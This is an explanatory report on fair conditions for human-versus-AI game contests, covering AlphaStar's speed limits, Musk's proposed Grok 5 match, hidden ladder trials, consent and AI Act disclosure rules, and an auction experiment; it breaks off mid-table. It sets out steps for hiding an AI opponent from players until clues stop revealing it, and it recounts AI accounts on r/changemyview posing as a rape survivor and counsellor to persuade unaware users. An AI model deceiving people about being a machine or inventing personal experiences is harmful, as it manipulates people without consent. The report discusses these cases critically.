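AlphaStar's burst of 495 APM against MaNa was about 41 actions in five seconds. Professionals usually peak at 200 to 350 APM in combat, or about 17 to 29 actions in five seconds. If actions are counted the same way in all these figures, the new cap is about half of AlphaStar's old peak and within the professional range.

But they don't quite, as the APM that StarCraft II recorded during the ladder games makes clear:

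| Race | Average, AlphaStar | Average, humans | Peak, AlphaStar | Peak, humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 200 | 260 | 755 | 890 |
| Protoss | 205 | 234 | 621 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | 259 | 317 | 1,192 | 4,199 |

AlphaStar's peak actions per minute (APM) are far above its cap of 264, partly because the cap ignores duplicate actions, which APM includes. Each AlphaStar action also does more than a person's, because it specifies the units, the order and the target at once, while a person selects the units, presses a key and then clicks on the map. Vinyals and colleagues warn that converting between the two counts is not simple, and 22 of AlphaStar's actions probably achieve more than 22 of a human's.

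AlphaStar's peak actions per minute (APM) are substantially lower than those of humans, but the human peaks are a poor standard. Nobody makes 4,199 separate decisions in a minute. A player can reach such a figure by holding down a key, which on a suitably adjusted computer repeats more than 100 times a second. If an organiser capped a machine at the highest human APM on record, the machine could make every one of those actions a different, exact command. A cap based on what professionals do in combat would be much stricter. Korzekwa suggests using the lowest combat peak at which a professional still won, which was 215 APM in his replays, because people have shown that they can win without going faster.

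A cap measured over five seconds also allows short bursts. StarCraft's clock advances in steps of 45 milliseconds, so if AlphaStar acted on every step, it could use its 22 actions within one second and then do nothing for four. Adding a cap on actions per second would prevent this. The organiser should also measure every cap over a rolling window, because with fixed blocks a machine could put 22 actions at the end of one block and 22 at the start of the next.

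AlphaStar's reactions had two sources of delay. About 110 milliseconds passed between the game producing an observation and AlphaStar's action taking effect. AlphaStar also decided in advance when to look again, on average after 370 milliseconds and sometimes after several seconds. If it had looked exactly every 370 milliseconds, an event would have waited 185 milliseconds on average for the next look, giving an average reaction time of about 295 milliseconds and a maximum of 480. Because the real intervals varied, the average was somewhat longer. That is still faster than the 559 milliseconds people took to react to a newly visible opponent in Quake III, but the two games require different reactions.

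The camera gave AlphaStar full information about only one screen-sized part of the map. For visible enemy units outside that area, it received only their owner, type and position. AlphaStar could still select units anywhere on the map and aim at places outside the camera more accurately than people can. It also received facts that a person has to infer or remember, such as how soon an enemy unit could fire again. Vinyals and colleagues believe that it made little use of the extra ways to select and aim, because it had first learned by imitating human games.

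TLO, who had lost to the faster version, advised on the limits and approved them. He wrote that AlphaStar's control was excellent and precise but "doesn't feel superhuman", and that it no longer caught everything when he attacked in several places. His opinion is useful because he had played both versions, but he was also on the AlphaStar team and co-authored the paper. Other organisers would do better to get approval from professionals with no part in the project.

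### What tighter and looser caps did

Vinyals and colleagues trained further versions of AlphaStar under seven limits on its actions, ranging from no actions to no limit. They used one map, only Protoss against Protoss games and a restricted amount of training, and rated each version on its games against a fixed set of other AlphaStar agents. On their scale, a program that never acts scores 0 and StarCraft's built-in "Elite" opponent scores about 600.

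The version with AlphaStar's own cap scored 1,540, the highest of the seven. Tightening the cap made AlphaStar weaker, as expected, but so did doubling or removing it, which Vinyals and colleagues call surprising. They suggest that a faster agent may spend its training refining small-scale fighting instead of learning a variety of strategies.

Speed may still give a machine an advantage over people, because the test opponents were other programs, which can respond to fast play in ways that humans can't. The training was also limited, and a fast agent might catch up with more training. The result does show that a speed cap affects what a machine learns as well as what it can do in a match. Organisers should therefore announce the cap before developers begin training. Otherwise, a machine that has learned to win by speed may play badly when it is first capped on the day of the match, and its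 score would understate what its developers could have built under the rules.

In a test with agents that had only imitated human games, the camera interface reduced the win rate against the built-in Elite opponent from 96% to 87%, a loss of about 220 Elo points. This supports Korzekwa's view that the camera hurt the version MaNa beat, although playing a simple built-in program is very different from playing a professional.

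### Should a machine have limits at all?

Korzekwa thinks that people who follow AI progress should care most about whether machines make better decisions. Everyone already knows that computers are fast, so people learn little from a win through speed. By contrast, Haomiao Huang argues in an article discussed by Canaan and colleagues that AlphaStar research is meant to produce techniques for complex real-world problems, so it is good when a program finds a strategy that makes full use of its strengths. Canaan and colleagues agree that high speed could be extremely desirable outside games.

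I think both views are reasonable, but they suit different claims. An organiser who claims only that the machine will win needs no cap, as long as the report says there was none. A cap is necessary if the claim is that the machine plays more intelligently, because fast control can make up for poor strategy and nobody knows by how much. With enough games, the organiser could play some with the cap and some without it, and report both scores.

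For contests that do need limits, Canaan and colleagues start from Peter Stone and colleagues' proposal that football between humans and robots should preserve the essence of the game. Under Stone's rules, robots should not run much faster than people and should communicate only through sounds that people can hear. The table applies Canaan and colleagues' seven dimensions of fairness to a match that Elon Musk proposed in 2025.

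| Dimension | What the organiser should ask | What Musk's conditions covered |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Do both sides receive the game in the same form? | A camera pointed at the monitor, with normal human eyesight |
| Output | Do both have the same actions, speed and precision? | Human reaction time and click rate |
| Experience | Have both played the game for as long, under the same conditions? | Nothing |
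| Knowledge | Can both use the same recorded information? | Nothing |
| Compute | Do both have the same computing power, and how would anyone measure it? | Nothing |
| Psychological | Do fear, joy and fatigue affect both? | Nothing |
| Common sense | Do both know the same things about the world outside the game? | Nothing |

### Grok 5 against T1

Musk announced on 25 November 2025 that he wanted Grok 5, the next model from his company xAI, to play the best human League of Legends team in 2026. League of Legends is a five-a-side game similar to Dota 2. GameRevolution's *Elon Musk wants LoL World 2025 champions to face his Grok AI* quotes his two conditions. The machine could watch the monitor only through a camera, with vision no sharper than a normal person's, and its "reaction latency and click rate" could be "no faster than human".

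PCGamesN's *Elon Musk wants Grok AI to challenge League of Legends' best esports* reported that T1, the Korean team that had just won its third straight world championship, accepted the challenge. Marc Merrill, a co-founder of Riot Games, which makes League of Legends, offered to discuss the idea.

T1 has not played its match against Grok 5. Seo (2025), in *Faker, Let's Compete*, reported that the model was expected to launch in the first quarter of 2026. In April, International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* reported that the match still had no date and that Riot had made no official statement. According to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), xAI had still not released Grok 5 on 7 December, and Musk had said in November that it might need another two or three months, which would delay it beyond the year he had chosen for the match.

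Musk's conditions are stricter about input than AlphaStar's were, because AlphaStar received a list of units and never had to recognise anything on a screen. But they don't specify which human sets the speed limit. Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) took it to mean average human ability, while International Business Times took it to mean a professional's. In StarCraft the difference is large, since Korzekwa normally played at 50 APM and MaNa at 270. The conditions also don't specify whether the limit on clicks covers key presses, which League of Legends players use for many of their most important actions, or whether it applies to average speed or to the fastest second of a fight.

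The conditions also don't limit accuracy. Canaan and colleagues note that OpenAI Five had a reaction time of 200 milliseconds, in theory comparable to a human's, yet some of its play still looked impossible for people. The AI researcher Mike Cook singled out how precisely it interrupted opponents' spells and coordinated powerful abilities. Any machine that reacted at human speed but never missed would have the same advantage.

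The camera rule is also less clear than it looks. A person with 20/20 vision sees sharply only near the point they are looking at, and Canaan and colleagues mention the eye's blind spots and its lower resolution towards the edges. If Grok 5's camera saw the whole monitor sharply, the machine could read the overview map and every health bar at once, while a person would have to look at them one at a time. But a machine with only a camera would miss the game's sounds, which human players hear through headphones.

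Because League of Legends is a team game, it also matters whether one program controls all five characters or five separate copies each see one screen. Musk did not say which it would be. A single program could coordinate all five characters without having to communicate. Critics of OpenAI Five complained of the same advantage, and a Motherboard article compared it to a team with telepathy. One solution, based on Stone's rule for robot footballers, is to let the five copies communicate only over a voice channel like the one the humans use.

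The terms of the Deep Blue match hurt Kasparov in the dimensions of experience and knowledge. Anyone can study T1's professional games, but the conditions gave the team no right to see Grok 5 play or to practise against it. They also set no limit on how many games the machine could play beforehand. Musk said that Grok 5 would be able to play any game by reading the instructions and experimenting, which could involve anywhere from ten games to ten million.

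Common sense may favour people less than it did in 2019, when Canaan and colleagues wrote that it heavily favoured humans. Their examples were knowing that dragons are dangerous and that coins are worth collecting. AlphaStar had to learn such things from games, but the text used to train a language model already includes them, along with a great deal of advice about League of Legends.

Sheep Esports reported that most commentators made T1 the favourites, partly because of the limits on the machine. Those limits leave so much open that they could turn out to be severe or almost meaningless. A workable version would name a reference group, such as professionals in the previous season's matches, and measure how many clicks and key presses they make during team fights. It would cap the machine at their typical rate over any one second and any five seconds, take its reaction delays and aiming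 errors from the same recordings, and give each of the five characters its own screen. The organiser would then publish the machine's full command log, because such a log allowed Korzekwa to find the bursts behind AlphaStar's modest average.

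## Hide the machine from its opponents

A machine that acts at human speed is easier to pass off as a person. In the summer of 2019, AlphaStar played on StarCraft II's European ladder under anonymous account names, and its opponents did not know which of their games were against it. According to Blizzard Entertainment's announcement of the trial, *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, DeepMind wanted to see how the program performed when players used "their usual mix of strategies". An open match can't test this, because the players know they are facing a machine.

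An organiser who wants to run a hidden test can follow these steps:

1. Choose the pool of opponents, tell its members that some of their games may be against a machine, and let them refuse.
2. Freeze the machine. Fix the number of games, the way of calculating the score and the rule for stopping early.
3. Mix recordings of the machine's games with recordings of human games, and ask experienced players to pick out the machine. Remove the clues they used, and repeat until they do no better than chance.
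4. Enter the machine under several ordinary-looking accounts and let the normal matchmaking choose its opponents. Don't tell the machine who they are.
5. Watch the forums where players compare notes, and log the moment when anyone identifies an account. Report the games before and after that moment separately.
6. At the end, ask players what they thought they were playing, then tell them which games were against the machine and publish the games.

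DeepMind did most of this, but players still recognised AlphaStar partway through.

### AlphaStar on the ladder

StarCraft II players in Europe saw a popup with a button to opt in to matches against AlphaStar, and could change their answer at any time from a menu. Vinyals and colleagues say that most of them opted in, and AlphaStar played nobody else. Blizzard would not say when AlphaStar would play or how often, and AlphaStar did not receive its opponents' identities either. Blizzard did say that the program would not learn from these games, so each version stayed fixed. It also said that losing to AlphaStar would lower a player's rating like any other loss.

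These opponents knew that a machine might be in the pool, so they were not quite naive. A player who suspected an opponent of being a machine could try anti-computer play, and might mistakenly use it against a human. People who opted in may have been more curious about machines than people who refused. Most players agreed, so this probably didn't distort the result much. An organiser could check by comparing the two groups' ratings and their records against humans.

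DeepMind tested AlphaStar at three stages of training, with a separate program for each of StarCraft II's three races. MMR is the game's rating system, similar to Elo.

| Version | Training | Games per race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Imitating human games only | 30, from a new account | Average MMR 3,699, above 84% of players |
| Mid | 27 days of play against other versions | 60, from a new account | Within the top 0.5% of players |
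| Final | 44 days of play against other versions | 30, starting from Mid's ratings | 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran, 5,835 as Zerg |

AlphaStar's final ratings were above those of 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked European players. It won 61 of its last 90 games, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. It won 25 of those games as Protoss, 18 as Terran and 18 as Zerg.

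A ladder win rate is hard to interpret without the opponents' ratings, because the matchmaking system looks for opponents of about the player's own strength. A strong player with a new account meets weak opponents first and wins almost every game, but meets professionals near the top. A 68% win rate is therefore compatible with such a high rank. The three accounts that players identified as AlphaStar in July had won 158 of 180 games, or 88%, but they almost certainly belonged to the Mid version, which was weaker than the one that later won 68%.

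The rating corrects for this. Blizzard's model gives the chance that a player rated r beats an opponent rated r′ as approximately

P(win) = Φ((r − r′) / 568),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a lead of 568 points means an 84% chance of winning. A player who wins 60% of games is about 144 points better than the average opponent, and one who wins 83% is about 550 points better. Vinyals and colleagues chose the rating that made AlphaStar's actual results most likely, given the ratings of the people it had played. This let them start its new accounts at randomly chosen ratings without biasing the result. They tested the method on 200 recent games by TLO, the professional on their team, and got 6,334. Blizzard's system had given him an average of 6,336.

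With only 30 games per race, the ratings are rough. For a player who wins 18 games out of 30, the standard error is about 130 points, so a 95% interval is about 260 points either way. The Terran version's 213-point lead over the Zerg version could easily be luck. The Protoss version's 440-point lead over the Zerg version is more than two standard errors and is probably real.

TLO lost 5–0 to the faster AlphaStar. On the ladder, the best of the slower versions was rated 61 points below him, which implies that it would win about 46% of games between them. The two results come from different programs under different limits, so they don't contradict each other, but the 5–0 alone gives a misleading idea of how AlphaStar compared with professionals.

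### How players recognised it

By 28 July 2019, less than three weeks after the announcement, players on Reddit had picked out three accounts. *Where's AlphaStar?* (Gong, 2019) lists what they noticed. All three had "barcode" names, strings of capital I and small l that look alike. Each had played exactly 60 games, with 53, 53 and 52 wins. They often greeted opponents with "gl hf", short for "good luck, have fun". The replays, which record a player's commands, showed no control groups.

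Nearly every serious human player uses control groups, which are sets of units stored under number keys for quick selection. AlphaStar specified its units directly through a software interface, and one Reddit user argued that this was why no control groups appeared in the replays. Gong notes that nobody had confirmed the theory. Scientific American reports that players also saw actions in the replays that would be extremely hard or impossible for a person.

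Most of these clues are weak evidence alone, because plenty of humans hide behind barcode names and "gl hf" is ordinary politeness. Several together can be strong evidence. If three of the 90,000 accounts on a server belong to the machine, the odds against any one account being the machine's are 30,000 to 1. A clue that the machine always shows, and that one human account in a hundred shows, multiplies the odds that an account is the machine's by 100. Three such clues, if they are independent, multiply the odds by a million, which makes them about 33 to 1 that the account is the machine's. With only two of the clues, the odds are 3 to 1 that it belongs to a person. An organiser who can't remove every clue can therefore still gain a lot by removing one.

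Vinyals and colleagues write that players broke the Mid version's anonymity after 50 games, so the team stopped testing it while its rating was still rising. Its final rating was therefore probably too low. If the 50 games were counted per account, up to 30 of its 180 games came after that point, against opponents who could have known they were facing an AI. The published ratings don't separate those games from the earlier ones.

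For the final version, DeepMind spread the games over several accounts and switched between them regularly. The accounts no longer had matching totals, and each had a shorter history for players to search. AlphaStar still sent its commands the same way, so an observer with a replay could presumably still have looked for missing control groups. A stricter fix would make the program select units as a person does, or have the game company withhold its replays until the trial ends.

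Suspicion can also spoil a hidden test even when it is wrong. Korzekwa describes how players during the trial tried to work out whether they had met the agent, and some posted replays of games in which they thought they had. Some of them may have been wrong. A player who mistakes a human for AlphaStar plays that human differently, while one who mistakes AlphaStar for a human plays much as they would in a blind test. The result depends on what each opponent believed during the game, which the win–loss record doesn't show.

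### What the ladder rating leaves out

Vinyals and colleagues say they chose blind conditions to estimate AlphaStar's strength against roughly constant opposition. They add that the games "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". The ladder rating therefore gives almost no information about P(k), the score against people with k games of practice. An opponent who found a weakness could not request a rematch, because the matchmaking system chose the pairings and Blizzard kept the program's account names secret.

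AlphaStar showed hints of weakness. One professional beat it with an army made up entirely of flying units, which it handled badly. Dave Churchill, a researcher who works on StarCraft programs, thought it was vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before, according to the Nature article that Scientific American reprinted. One such loss could easily occur in thirty games per race, each against whichever opponent the system supplied. Nobody could tell from those games whether the same trick would have worked ten times in a row, as split-pushing did against OpenAI Five.

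Hidden games don't show how people play when they know they face a machine and can practise against it. An organiser can test this by adding a second, open phase. After the hidden games, the organiser reveals which account was the machine's and lets players of similar rating challenge the same frozen version as often as they like. The results of each person's first open game show roughly what the announcement changed, and later games show what practice adds.

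DeepMind and Blizzard had a chance to do something similar. *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google's DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II* (Mamiit) reports that visitors to BlizzCon, Blizzard's convention in Anaheim, could play AlphaStar on 1 and 2 November 2019. They all knew they were playing an AI. Blizzard's president, J. Allen Brack, told them from the stage, "You will not win", but then conceded that three of them would, according to mxdwn (2019). Neither account gives the results of the games.

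Scores alone would not have shown much. By Blizzard's formula, a player rated 4,000 has about a 0.02% chance of beating a program rated 6,000, so most visitors would have lost whether or not they knew they were facing one. A useful comparison needs visitors rated close to the program, and enough games from each to detect a change. It also requires that the organiser not tell them beforehand that they will lose, because that alone could make them give up early.

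### Go, Stratego and Diplomacy

DeepMind had already tested a Go program in secret. From 29 December 2016 to 4 January 2017, a new version of AlphaGo, now usually called Master, played professionals on internet servers under account names such as Magister and won all 60 games. DeepMind revealed its identity only at the end, but the later opponents probably suspected an AI more than the first ones did, because it was winning every game against professionals and playing more than eight games a day.

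Sixty wins in 60 games are compatible with a true win rate as low as about 94%. In May 2017 the same version played Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, in an open match and won 3–0, taking the first game by half a point. Three wins in three games are compatible with a true rate as low as 29%, and the open games also allowed far more thinking time than the fast online games. So nobody can tell from the two events whether knowing the opponent helped.

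In April 2022, DeepMind's program DeepNash played ranked games of Stratego on Gravon, an online server for human players. Stratego is a board game in which each side hides the ranks of its pieces, so bluffing matters. DeepNash won 42 of 50 games, or 84%, which placed it third in the server's ranking. Without knowing whether its opponents knew the account was an AI, we can't tell whether the 84% measures its strength against naive opponents or informed ones. Over fifty games, regular players on a small server would also have had time to talk to one another about the account.

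Hiding the machine matters for another reason in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players gain ground mainly by cooperating. If six of them know that the seventh is a program, they can agree to attack it first. Its score would then reflect the alliance against it rather than its own play.

Meta's program Cicero, which negotiates with the other players in written messages, entered an online league anonymously in 2022. It played 40 games against 82 people, who did not know that one of the players was a machine. Cicero's average score was 25.8% and its opponents' was 12.4%, where an equal share among seven players would be 14.3%. After one game, a player mentioned that an account might be a bot, but the others did not follow up. Staying hidden was more impressive than it would have been in a game without conversation, because any message could have given Cicero away, although the league's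 short time limits left players little chance to examine what it wrote.

Diplodocus, another Meta program, plays the version of Diplomacy without messages. In 2022 it took part in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. The people knew that programs were playing but not which of the seven players in a game was one, so they could not target the program but could play more suspiciously against everyone. Meta entered two versions of Diplodocus, which finished first and third by Elo rating.

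An earlier Diplomacy program faced the opposite conditions. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) reports that the researchers invited Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, to look for weaknesses. One expert at a time played against six copies of the same program, for 35 games per program, five as each power. For each power, the human first played an older program, DipNet, then a new program that imitated human play, and finally SearchBot, which added search to that imitation. The humans' average score was 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against the imitation program and 5.7% against SearchBot.

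That order gave the humans practice before they met the strongest program, so a lack of time to learn can't explain the fall. It makes a better test of exploitation than the hidden games of Cicero or Diplodocus. But a score against six copies doesn't translate into a score for one copy among six people. The copies share habits and may play well together, while a lone program faces six humans who play differently. The two setups measure different things, and Meta's researchers never ran both on the same program with the same players.

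### The Blade & Soul "Blind Match"

In 2018 the South Korean company NCSOFT tested fighting programs against professionals in one-on-one matches of its online martial-arts game Blade & Soul, first in private and then at the game's world championship in Seoul. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Rho and colleagues, 2019) describes three programs, trained to fight aggressively, defensively or in a balanced style. Each program's decisions took effect after an average delay of 230 milliseconds, to match the reactions of professional players. The programs and the professionals used the same character class and skills.

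In the private tests, two former world champions from the team GC Busan played as many games as they wanted against each style. The programs won 18 and lost 9. At the championship, three other professionals played in what the company called the Blind Match, and the programs won 3 and lost 4.

| | Aggressive | Balanced | Defensive | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private tests, two professionals | 9–1 | 4–5 | 5–3 | 18–9 |
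| Blind Match, three professionals | 2–0 | 1–2 | 0–2 | 3–4 |

It's unclear who was blind in these matches, so the machine's worse results may not be evidence about the effect of hiding it from its opponents. *Reinforcement Learning in Action*, a talk by team members Chung and Rho, calls the games "blind matches" without defining the term. Baek (2018), in *NCSOFT dives deep into AI technology*, describes an AI player that the organisers introduced at the event. The professionals may not have known which style of program they would face, or they may have learned only afterwards that they had fought a machine.

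Even if the three professionals did not know they were playing a program, the comparison would not isolate the effect of blinding, because different people played in the two conditions. The two from GC Busan could return for more games and learn from them, while the others had two or three games each. The two groups may also have differed in skill at this character class. Either difference could raise or lower the programs' score.

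Seven games are also too few to distinguish a real drop from chance. The programs won 21 of the 34 games. If those wins were spread at random, three or fewer would fall in the seven Blind Match games about 23% of the time. An organiser would need about 65 games in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop in the win rate from 67% to 43%.

The mix of styles explains a little of the gap. At the rates from the private tests, two aggressive, three balanced and two defensive games would give the programs about 4.4 wins, compared with 4.7 if every game were equally winnable. They won three, so the shortfall is about 1.4 wins. The aggressive program's 11–1 total is more striking. Based on an interview after the private tests, Oh and colleagues suggest that people often need short breaks between exchanges, which the aggressive program never allowed. That concerns how the program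 played (the opponent effect), and it appears in both conditions.

NCSOFT could have studied blinding with this game by having the same professionals play the same programs twice, once with the opponent's identity announced and once without. Half the players would have started in each condition, so that the effect of practice wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of blinding.

### Asking for consent

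Hiding a machine deceives people, and some of them care whether they are playing one, so an organiser has to decide how much to tell them and when. In AlphaStar's trial, players chose whether to enter the pool, knowing in advance that they might face a machine, that the result would count and that DeepMind would use the replays. They did not know which game would be against the machine. This is the usual compromise for games, because people can agree to be deceived about a detail if they understand what kind of detail it is.

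The trial differed in two ways from the description the players had agreed to. Blizzard's notice said that AlphaStar could move units only to places within its camera view, and that caps applied to its actions per minute and per second. In the trial, the cap covered five-second windows, and AlphaStar could aim many of its commands outside the camera view. Blizzard had warned that the plans might change, but an organiser who changes the conditions after people have agreed should still send them the new ones, especially if the change favours the machine.

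DeepMind (2019) says that AlphaStar played on the same maps and under the same conditions as human players. DeepMind also published all the replays, so anyone who had played against AlphaStar could find the game. Publishing replays is part of a debriefing, in which the organiser tells people afterwards what happened to them. A fuller debriefing would send each player a message naming the game and let them withdraw their data. It could also return the rating points they lost to the machine, which matters most for players who met a strong program while its new account still had a low rating.

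In 2025 the public learned that University of Zurich researchers had secretly tested AI accounts on r/changemyview without users' consent. People use the Reddit forum to post an opinion and invite strangers to change it. Between November 2024 and March 2025 the accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. Some accounts posed as particular kinds of people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, another model first guessed the user's age, gender and politics from their past posts to tailor the argument. The researchers told the forum's moderators only after they had collected the data.

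According to a draft of the results, the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did. The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and complained to the university. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company would make formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish.

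The researchers argued that asking for consent would have made the experiment impossible, because people argue differently when they know they may be reading a machine's posts. They also said the subject was important enough to justify going without consent. The first argument applies to every hidden test and doesn't show that no other design would work. The forum could have asked its members to opt in, as Blizzard did, and the moderators pointed out that OpenAI had measured persuasion with posts from the same forum without running bots on unsuspecting users. Besides hiding that they were machines, the accounts invented personal experiences to win arguments on subjects that matter in people's lives, which does much more harm than beating someone at StarCraft with a hidden program.

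Hiding a machine in a game with no conversation therefore needs less justification than hiding one in a conversation. Cicero falls between the two, because it negotiated in words with people who thought it was human, but Diplomacy players expect their opponents to mislead them and the effects stay within the game.

### When the law requires disclosure

In the European Union, organisers must also consider Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that those people learn, by the start of their first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. The duty doesn't apply if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person in the circumstances. That exception covers the computer opponent in a single-player game's practice mode, but not an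 AI playing through an anonymous account on a ladder for human players, because the account is meant to keep people from noticing.

The Act exempts AI systems built and put into service solely for scientific research and development, which would probably cover a program like AlphaStar. It also exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A company that secretly tries out a commercial opponent on a public server before release would therefore have a much weaker claim to an exemption.

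If neither exception applies, a notice like Blizzard's may not be enough. The Act requires that people know they *are* interacting with an AI, and a player who has opted in to a ladder trial knows only that they *might* be. A regulator could read the opt-in generously, but relying on that would be risky for an organiser, since breaches of Article 50 carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is narrower. It forbids hiding a bot's identity in order to sell something or influence a vote, and would not cover an ordinary game.

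The exceptions apply only to the AI Act. A research trial is still subject to a university's ethics committee, the game company's terms of service and data-protection law. The Zurich experiment broke a forum's rules against undisclosed AI comments. The organiser should therefore get the platform's written permission before the first hidden game, and agree with it on the wording of the notice and the date when players will learn which games were against the machine.

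## Measure what the label does and what players believed

The gap between a machine's scores in hidden and open matches usually doesn't measure the effect of the announcement alone, because something else has changed as well, such as the players in NCSOFT's Blade & Soul tests. To isolate that effect, an organiser has to vary the announcement while keeping the machine the same. The organiser also has to find out what the players believed, because people don't always believe what they are told.

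### Cross the label with the opponent

Suppose a chess site wants to know whether people resign earlier against a program than against a person. It randomly assigns volunteers to four groups. Half of them play a program and half play a person of about the same strength. Within each half, the site tells some players that the opponent is a program and the rest that it is a person. The table gives invented figures for the share of players who resign before move 40.

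| | Told "a program" | Told "a person" |
|---|---|---|
| Faces a program | 50% | 38% |
| Faces a person | 30% | 18% |

The label effect is the difference between the two figures in each row, which is 12 percentage points. The opponent effect is the difference between the two figures in each column, which is 20 points. An organiser who compares an open match against the program (50%) with ordinary games between people (18%) sees a 32-point gap and can't tell how much of it comes from the label. If the label made a 12-point difference against the program but none against a person, the site would have to report the two rows separately.

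Two of these four groups hear something false. Many experimental economists refuse to deceive participants, partly because people who have caught one lie stop trusting later instructions. The site could avoid lying by telling 200 players that they have a one-in-four chance of facing a program, telling another 200 that the chance is three in four, and drawing opponents at those odds. About 50 players in each group would meet the less likely opponent, so all four combinations of label and opponent would occur without deception. But both groups stay unsure who they are playing, so the label is weaker than a definite one, and two of the combinations would have only about 50 players each.

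### A live auction with truthful labels

Ferraz and Houf used a design of this kind in February and March 2026 with 1,395 people in the UK, recruited through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Each person played 30 rounds of an auction against the same opponent for a prize of 100 points. Each click raised a player's bid to 5 points above the highest bid so far. When a round ended, both players paid their final bids, but only the higher bidder won the prize.

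These rules trap people into bidding too much. A player who has bid 95 against an opponent's 100 loses 95 points by stopping, but only 5 by bidding 105 and winning. The opponent then faces the same choice. Only the trailing player could end a round, by conceding or by doing nothing for ten seconds. Participants earned a penny for every 5 points in their final total, and a negative total cost them nothing.

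Participants played against each other or against one of two AI players, which had learned from about 104,000 decisions by 206 pairs of humans. The imitating AI copied typical choices, while the optimising AI gave more weight to successful ones. Both paused before bidding, for somewhat longer than people do, and neither changed during the experiment.

Before the auction, participants read a description that named one type of opponent, said the opponent was equally likely to be either of two types, or mentioned only "an opponent". Every description was true, so some combinations of description and opponent could not occur. The table gives the number of pairs in each combination.

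| Description | Faced a human | Faced the imitating AI | Faced the optimising AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an opponent" | 49 | 56 | 55 |
| "a human" | 206 | – | – |
| "AI trained to imitate humans" | – | 52 | – |
| "AI trained to play optimally" | – | – | 55 |
| Human or imitating AI | 28 | 59 | – |
| Human or optimising AI | 27 | – | 59 |
| Imitating or optimising AI | – | 54 | 55 |
| "human or AI" | 52 | 60 | 58 |
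| "an AI" | – | 55 | 53 |

The analysis starts from pairs of humans whose description of the other player said only "an opponent". A pair's price is its closing bid averaged over 30 rounds, and the median price for these pairs was 56.2 points. The model adds one amount for each type of opponent that the description mentioned and another for the opponent the person actually faced. The prize is 100 points, so each point is 1% of it.

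| Condition | Change in median price | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Description mentioned a human | +6.7 | 0.021 |
| Description mentioned an AI trained to play optimally | −8.8 | 0.013 |
| Description mentioned an AI trained to imitate humans | +0.3 | 0.93 |
| Description mentioned only "an AI" | −3.2 | 0.28 |
| Faced the imitating AI | −9.3 | 0.016 |
| Faced the optimising AI | −9.3 | 0.004 |

The predicted price is 56.2 + 6.7 − 8.8 − 9.3 = 44.8 points for someone who read that the opponent was either a human or an AI trained to play optimally, and who faced the AI.

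The two descriptions that changed prices seem to have affected how often people raised their own bid when already ahead, which costs money without the opponent forcing it. People who read that they might face a human made about 0.6 more of these raises per round, and people who read that they might face an optimising machine made about 0.7 fewer. Neither description detectably changed how often people responded to a higher bid. Ferraz and Houf did not plan this part of the analysis in advance, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the result.

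The machines' play also affected prices. In the first round, auctions against an AI closed at a median of about 75 points, compared with about 47 between two people, but by the third or fourth round they closed at lower prices than auctions between people. The AI players never conceded when they were only one step behind, so a person could win a round only by raising while ahead, and people learned to do that far more often. Both players finished with positive earnings in 14.9% of human pairs but in 5.1% of pairs with an AI. A machine built to reach truces might well have had the opposite effect.

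The machine was trained to play optimally, as its description said, but it did not play especially well. Its median score over 30 rounds was −85 points, and the imitating AI's was −102. People who bid less against the supposedly optimal machine were therefore reacting more to its description than to its skill. Organisers can cause the same reaction with a press release about how strong a program is.

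These effects are on prices, not wins. A lower price means the players wasted less money, so the experiment doesn't show whether a label makes people play better or worse. In a game contest, the organiser should use the same design to measure how the label affects the machine's score.

### Why assignment by session matters

The main weakness of the experiment is that Ferraz and Houf assigned descriptions to whole sessions, and there were only 12 sessions. The session that promised a human opponent ran first, in February, because its games supplied the training data for the AI players. Every session that mentioned an optimising machine ran between 19 and 22 March. If people on Prolific in late March bid more cautiously for some other reason, part of that difference could be mistaken for an effect of the label.

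The reported margins of error treat each pair as independent and so leave out differences between sessions. Suppose that sessions account for just 2% of the variation in prices. With about 86 pairs per session, the usual correction for clustered data multiplies the variance of a label estimate by roughly

1 + (86 − 1) × 0.02 = 2.7,

which makes the margin of error about 1.6 times as wide. The interval for mentioning a human would widen from 1.0–12.3 points to about −2.6 to 16, and the interval for the optimising machine would also include zero. The correction is only approximate for medians, and nobody knows whether the sessions really differed that much. All sessions had the same listing, pay and entry conditions, which makes large differences less likely.

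The evidence that "an AI" and "an AI trained to play optimally" have different effects is much weaker than the evidence for a difference between a possible human and a possible optimising machine, where the gap was 15.5 points. Ferraz and Houf conclude that the content of the description matters, since the plain label had no detectable effect. But its p-value of 0.28 implies an interval from about −9 to +3 points, which includes the −8.8 they found for the optimising machine.

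An organiser can avoid the session problem by having the software choose a description at random for each person who arrives. The groups then play on the same days, so differences between days affect all of them equally.

### Check what players believed

After the last round, participants guessed whether they had faced a human or an AI and earned £0.15 for a correct answer. Medical researchers ask patients a similar question to find out whether a trial hid who received the drug. A common way to summarise the answers is the index that Bang, Ni and Davis (2004) proposed, which an evaluator calculates separately for each group:

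Bang's index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all guesses.

If participants may answer "don't know", those answers count in the bottom line only. The index is 1 if everyone guesses right, 0 if people do no better than a coin toss, and −1 if everyone guesses wrong. The auction gives these results:

| Opponent | Guessed human | Guessed AI | Bang's index |
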